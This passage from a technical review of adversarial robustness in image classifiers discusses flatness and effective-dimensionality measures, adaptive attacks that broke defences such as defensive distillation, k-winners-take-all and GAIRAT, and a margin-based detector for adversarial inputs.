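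Another flatness measure, based on how much random noise the weights can withstand, mainly separated robust networks from non-robust ones. Its values were above 5 for robust networks and below 5 for the rest. On attacked images, its τ was 0.59 with the gap and 0.61 with test robust accuracy, but among robust networks alone, its τ with the gap fell to 0.26.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, combined curvature with the size of the weights. Their weight-curvature index is

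sum over layers k of ‖W_k‖ × √(trace of H_k),

where ‖W_k‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer k, and H_k is the Hessian of the adversarial loss with respect to those weights. The formula comes from a bound on the loss for new data when random noise is added to the weights. More noise reduces a term that depends on the size of the weights but increases one that depends on curvature. Choosing the best amount of noise for each layer leaves the product of the two quantities.

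Unlike either quantity alone, the product stays the same when weights are rescaled in a way that leaves predictions unchanged. In a ReLU network without bias terms, for example, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes no prediction. If the first layer had a weight norm of 10 and a Hessian trace of 4, these become 20 and 1, but its contribution to the index is still 20 (10 × √4 = 20 × √1). Curvature alone would make the rescaled layer look flatter.

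The evidence for the index comes from tracking networks as they trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without techniques such as mixup and cutout. The index rose with robust loss on test images and with the generalization gap. This is a weaker test than comparing finished networks, because any quantity that keeps growing late in training will correlate with overfitting in the same run.

A later version of the paper examines the causes more closely, using a model in which training is stable only if every eigenvalue of the Hessian stays below a limit. The limit is 38 before the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Cutting the rate tenfold raises the limit to 380. In the adversarial training run, robust accuracy on test images jumped after the cut. Over the next 50 epochs, it declined while the largest eigenvalue grew about fourfold and the noise in the gradients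 doubled.

Kim and colleagues found no such link across networks. When training did not stop early, the robust networks with sharper losses tended to have smaller gaps. The two results are compatible, since curvature can rise as one network overfits and still be a poor way to rank different networks. Xu and Zhang also argue that fitting attacked images requires high curvature in a few directions, so the flattest solution need not be the best. Adversarial weight perturbation kept curvature low in their experiments and reduced overfitting, but it also left a high training loss.

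### Effective dimensionality

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, proposed effective dimensionality, a count of the directions in which changing the network's parameters noticeably affects the loss:

N = sum over i of λ_i / (λ_i + z),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the test loss and z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. With z = 1, the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 give 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.01, or about 2.4 effective dimensions.

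One study compared networks from several families on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using PGD and AutoAttack with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Networks with fewer effective dimensions generally kept more of their accuracy under attack. The main exceptions were the ResNet family on ImageNet and the VGG family on CIFAR. The study included only networks with ordinary training, so the trend cannot be explained by a mix of ordinary and robustly trained networks.

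The stronger correlations come from a second experiment, in which Khachaturov and Mullins trained ResNet-18 and two larger architectures in several ways. After they removed outliers, mostly poorly trained networks, a linear fit on effective dimension explained at least 73% of the variation in robustness for each architecture. Networks with 10 fewer effective dimensions kept about 5.5 percentage points more of their clean accuracy under attack.

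These fits appear to combine ordinary training with adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Ordinary training nearly always gave the highest dimensionality. As the eight invented networks show, this difference between ordinarily trained and robust networks could by itself produce a high R². Separate correlations for the robust networks would show whether effective dimensionality can help someone choose among them.

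Khachaturov and Mullins also divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, which can change how networks rank. In Yang and colleagues' Restricted ImageNet results, the network trained with TRADES (β = 6) keeps 92.4% of its clean accuracy under attack, and the adversarially trained network keeps 91.1%. But the adversarially trained network classifies slightly more attacked images correctly (82.25% against 82.13%) because its clean accuracy is higher.

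## What adaptive attacks show about claims of margin and smoothness

If an attack changes a network's prediction with a perturbation of size 0.02, the decision boundary is at most 0.02 away, but the boundary may still be that close if the attack fails. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as an asymmetry in which one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but anyone who makes such a claim has to show that no attack can succeed.

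Random noise almost never reaches the boundary of a linear classifier with thousands of small weights, even when an attack of the same size along the gradient succeeds.

An attack that follows gradients can fail if the gradients are uninformative. In several well-known defences, this failure raised the measured margin or the accuracy under attack while the boundary stayed close to the data.

### Defensive distillation

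Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained one network on the class probabilities produced by another. During training, both networks divided their scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. At test time, the second network used T = 1.

Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. On one of the networks tested, it also raised the average minimum number of input values that the attacker had to change by about 800%, which amounts to a claim about the input margin. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gains to gradients that had shrunk by a factor of 10^30. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

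The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the defence mostly rescales the scores. Dividing a network's scores by T during training leads it to produce scores about T times larger. On MNIST with T = 100, the absolute values of an image's ten scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

In an ordinary two-class network with a score gap of 1, the softmax probability changes by about 0.20 per unit of score gap. With a gap of 100, it changes by about 4 × 10^−44, which a computer usually rounds to zero. The boundary is in the same place in both cases, but in the second, an attack that relies on the gradient of the probability has no usable gradient.

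Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient and slightly changed how the attack chose pixels. On a distilled network, the attack's success rate at getting a digit classified as a chosen wrong digit rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 36.4 pixels altered on average. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner say this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation had moved the boundary farther from the inputs.

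A month later, Carlini and Wagner reported three new attacks, each for a different distance measure, that always succeeded on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues deliberately hid the gradient, which distillation had done by accident. They replaced the ReLU units with a k-winners-take-all function, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero.

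Suppose a layer has the values 2.00 and 1.99, sets the smaller to zero, and outputs the first minus the second, which is 2.00. If a tiny change to the input turns the values into 1.99 and 2.00, the output becomes −2.00. The gradient on either side of this jump does not indicate that it is there. A deep network of such layers has many of these jumps, so its loss near an image consists of small plateaus separated by steps. The scores have no finite Lipschitz constant across a step, so a Lipschitz bound gives no useful guarantee for a ball that contains one.

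*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) attacked two of these networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Xiao and colleagues had claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for the network with ordinary training and 50.0% for the one with adversarial training. At each of 100 steps, the attack used 20,000 random perturbations of the image to estimate the average direction in which the loss increased. Averaging smooths out the plateaus and reveals the overall slope. The attack reduced the two accuracies to 0% and 0.16%.

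A network of this design reaches more than 40% robust accuracy when adversarially trained with ordinary units, so the new function removed nearly all the benefit of that training. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds damaging perturbations. The new function hid the gradient, so the attack found weak ones, and classifying these correctly required little change to the boundary.

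### GAIRAT

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights each training image by an estimate of its margin, the number of PGD steps it withstands before its predicted label changes. Images that withstand more steps get less weight in the loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that more and more images become hard to attack as training proceeds, and that they would otherwise overwhelm the few vulnerable ones. The weighting starts after 30 epochs. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, GAIRAT had a higher error on attacked training images but a lower error on attacked test images.

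Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, modified PGD only by multiplying the logits by ten before computing the loss. This leaves every prediction unchanged, so any adversarial example the attack finds also fools the original network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The stronger attack uses 40 steps and five random starts.

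| Attack | Adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.62% | 85.49% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| The same, logits × 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| Stronger PGD | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| The same, logits × 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% |

If each network is judged by its lowest accuracy, GAIRAT falls from several points ahead of adversarial training to almost three points behind it. Running PGD for 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so lengthening the attack, the usual remedy, would not have revealed the problem.

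Hitaj and colleagues explain that larger logits restore the gradient's strength. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its strength should matter only if some values were rounded to zero. Another possible explanation is that the cross-entropy gradient combines the directions towards all the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the true class has a logit of 0.5, the closest rival 0.3, and eight other rivals 0. The closest rival then gets only 14% of the weight. Multiplying the logits by ten raises this to 72%, so the attack moves the input more directly towards that rival's region. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

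Step counts are also a poor measure of distance if something else slows PGD. PGD can then need many steps to get an image near the boundary misclassified, so GAIRAT gives that image little weight even though it is vulnerable.

The network trained with the weighting still classified more than 43% of the test images correctly under the modified attack, so it kept some robustness. Hitaj and colleagues also cite 59% accuracy under AutoAttack for a GAIRAT network trained with additional images, but they did not run AutoAttack on the network in the table.

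### How many published defences failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference. All nine were presented, without proof, as robust against an attacker who knows the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that the defence's own design makes useless. Of these seven, some used steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and others used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

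The attackers used a standard method for each kind of defence. If a defence included a step without a derivative, they replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If it was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. If it relied on a long computation, they rewrote the search in terms of variables that avoided it. Six of the nine defences failed completely, with accuracies of at most 9%, and a seventh failed partially, keeping 55%. The remaining two used adversarial training.

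Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the defences they selected from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but they had often borrowed it from work on a different defence. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|
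| Widely spaced class centres | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Random masking and reconstruction | 35% | 15% |
| The same with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors | 55% | 37% |

Athalye and colleagues covered nearly all the eligible papers from one conference, so seven out of nine fairly represents that year's defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose papers to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen does not estimate how often defences fail in general, even though they report every defence they originally selected, whatever the outcome.

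The first defence in the table trains the feature vectors of each class to gather around a fixed centre far from the other classes' centres, and predicts the class with the nearest centre. The highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, so the softmax saturated much as it does in a distilled network. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%, but an attack that moved the feature vector directly towards another class's centre lowered it to below 0.5%. A tiny change to the image could therefore move its feature vector between centres that were far apart in feature space.

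The original evaluation of the error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is impossible. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then get more than 10% of them right when the ten classes are equally common. The attack must have missed adversarial examples. It did so because a series of exponentials and logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable.

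This is one of five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues:

- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize researchers for treating the absence of these signs as proof that gradients are not obfuscated. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list of signs does not cover every case.

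Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Fixed attacks can still expose many failures, as AutoAttack did for the simpler margin losses that Brooks and colleagues tested. But AutoAttack does not replace an attack designed for a particular defence. On RobustBench, an adaptive attack lowered MeanSparse's accuracy to just below that of the network it was built on.

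### Claims that held

Adversarial training on its own held up under these tests. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 for Madry and colleagues' approach and did not invalidate the original claims. RobustBench now lists Madry and colleagues' network at 44.04% under AutoAttack, so stronger attacks have removed about three points. Adversarial training adds nothing to the finished network that would hide its gradients, and it changes the scores at perturbed inputs as well as clean ones. Its robust accuracy is still an upper estimate, but it has changed little in years of attacks.

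A valid Lipschitz certificate does not depend on the quality of any attack. An attacker can defeat a certified network only by making a change that exceeds the certified radius in the chosen norm, or by exploiting an error in the calculation.

### Margins in other norms

An L-infinity margin of 8/255 guarantees an L1 or L2 margin of only 8/255, because an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a single colour value. Athalye and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that training only on L-infinity perturbations gives limited robustness in other norms.

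Two linear classifiers show how much the distance to the boundary can differ between norms. The first is the one with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, and the second uses only 20 input values, each with a weight of ±0.5. Both have a score gap of 1, and the table gives their exact distances.

| Norm | 3,072 small weights | 20 large weights |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| L2 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| L1 | 100 | 2 |

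The second classifier has three times the L-infinity margin of the first but a fiftieth of the L1 margin. If its 20 values are all 0.5, halfway between darkest and brightest, an attacker can reach the boundary by moving four of them to an extreme. If the 20 values lie next to each other, a patch of seven pixels covers them all.

Training against L-infinity attacks can favour a classifier that withstands small changes to every feature at once but not a large change to a single feature. In the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier ignores thousands of weak features and relies on one strong one, so an attacker who can change that feature by a large amount can always fool it.

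Norms also measure spatial changes poorly. If a pattern of alternating black and white pixels moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel value changes by 1, the largest possible L-infinity distance. A person would see practically the same pattern, but a certificate at 8/255 does not cover the change.

Defences built for another norm have had the same problems as those for L-infinity. One of the thirteen compressed each image to protect against changes to a small number of pixels. Its inventors claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 of the 784 pixels, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that changing 25 can be enough to make people see a different digit. Their adaptive attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed against an undefended network.

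### Detecting adversarial inputs by their small margin

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed using margins to reject adversarial inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. An attacker who can change an input only by a limited amount has to use some of that change to reach the decision boundary, so the wrong class can lead by only a small margin.

Let q(x) be the logit margin of the clean image and q(x̂) the wrong class's lead at the adversarial example x̂. Between the two points, the gap between the original class and the wrong one must fall by at least q(x) + q(x̂). If the whole score vector has an L2 Lipschitz constant of L, a perturbation δ can change that gap by at most √2 L‖δ‖. Therefore

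q(x̂) ≤ √2 L‖δ‖ − q(x).

The defender does not know the clean image x, but q(x) cannot be negative if the network classified x correctly. Every successful adversarial example within a budget ε therefore has a margin of at most √2 Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, a detector that rejects all inputs with a margin of √2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.42 or less catches all of these examples.

Such a detector also rejects clean images with small margins. Zhang and colleagues report that on SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, it rejected 10.5% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95.0% at 1.0. In their comparison, rejecting every input whose certified radius is smaller than the budget removed 59.0% of clean images at 0.3. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 L, so the two rules are identical when they use the same L. The inequality alone therefore cannot explain why the detector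 rejected fewer clean images.

An ordinary pretrained network has no useful known value of L, so the paper's simpler practical detector estimates one. It starts from the received input z and runs ten attack steps within the budget to reach a point z′. With all margins measured for the class predicted at z, it then computes

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 ε)

and rejects the input if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 L′ε. Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), so the condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an input exactly when its own attack reaches the edge of the predicted class's region or goes beyond it.

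This test is reasonable even without the Lipschitz argument. If z is adversarial, the clean image lies within the budget and has a different label, so a perfect search would always find a point that triggers rejection. False alarms occur because the detector rejects any clean image on which it can fool the network. A second version also uses a nearby point with a large margin. Given the same z′, it rejects every input the first version rejects and possibly more.

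The table shows the share of clean images that the first version rejected. That version detected at least 94.9% of the successful adversarial examples from standard attacks in every case, and at least 99.6% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

| L2 budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
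| 0.5 | 92.7% | 29.8% | 34.4% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the detector makes an ordinary network almost unusable. Adversarial training helps because it leaves fewer clean images close to the boundary. Under the L-infinity norm, the second version rejected 90.5% of clean images at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

Zhang and colleagues also report what share of detections are formally certified, for example 76.4% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.1. A detection counts as certified if L′ is at least as large as the theorem requires for that adversarial example. Checking this requires the clean image, which a defender does not have for a new input. The percentage therefore applies only to the examples tested and does not guarantee that new attacks will be detected.

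The detectors were tested against an adaptive attack that used 100 steps to make the wrong class's lead as large as possible. On CIFAR-10, both versions caught every successful example, although the certified share for the first version at a budget of 0.1 fell from 76.4% to 9.0%. A more thorough estimate of L′ raised that share to 98.0%. On ImageNet, the first version caught only 87.4% of the successful examples at a budget of 0.1. At any budget, at most 2.8% of attempts fooled the network and escaped the first version, and at most 0.9% fooled it and escaped the second.

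To succeed, the attacker needs an adversarial example from which the detector's ten attack steps fail to find another label. The loss around such a point might be flat, or its gradient might point away from the clean image. A larger lead makes the detector's search harder, but this attack does not target the search itself.

Tramèr and colleagues defeated two earlier detectors by targeting what each one measured. The first rejected inputs whose logit differences changed too much under random noise, and had a claimed detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They cut detection to 17% by constructing adversarial examples whose logits matched those of a clean image from another class, and to 0% by also matching the logits under noise. The second detector combined a noise test with a count of the attack steps needed to change the label. Many points on the line between a clean image and a confidently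 misclassified version of it could pass both tests.

Zhang and colleagues' detector has an advantage over both, because a perfect search would catch every adversarial example within the budget. But its actual search takes ten steps, and the published adaptive test does not measure how often an attacker could make this search fail.
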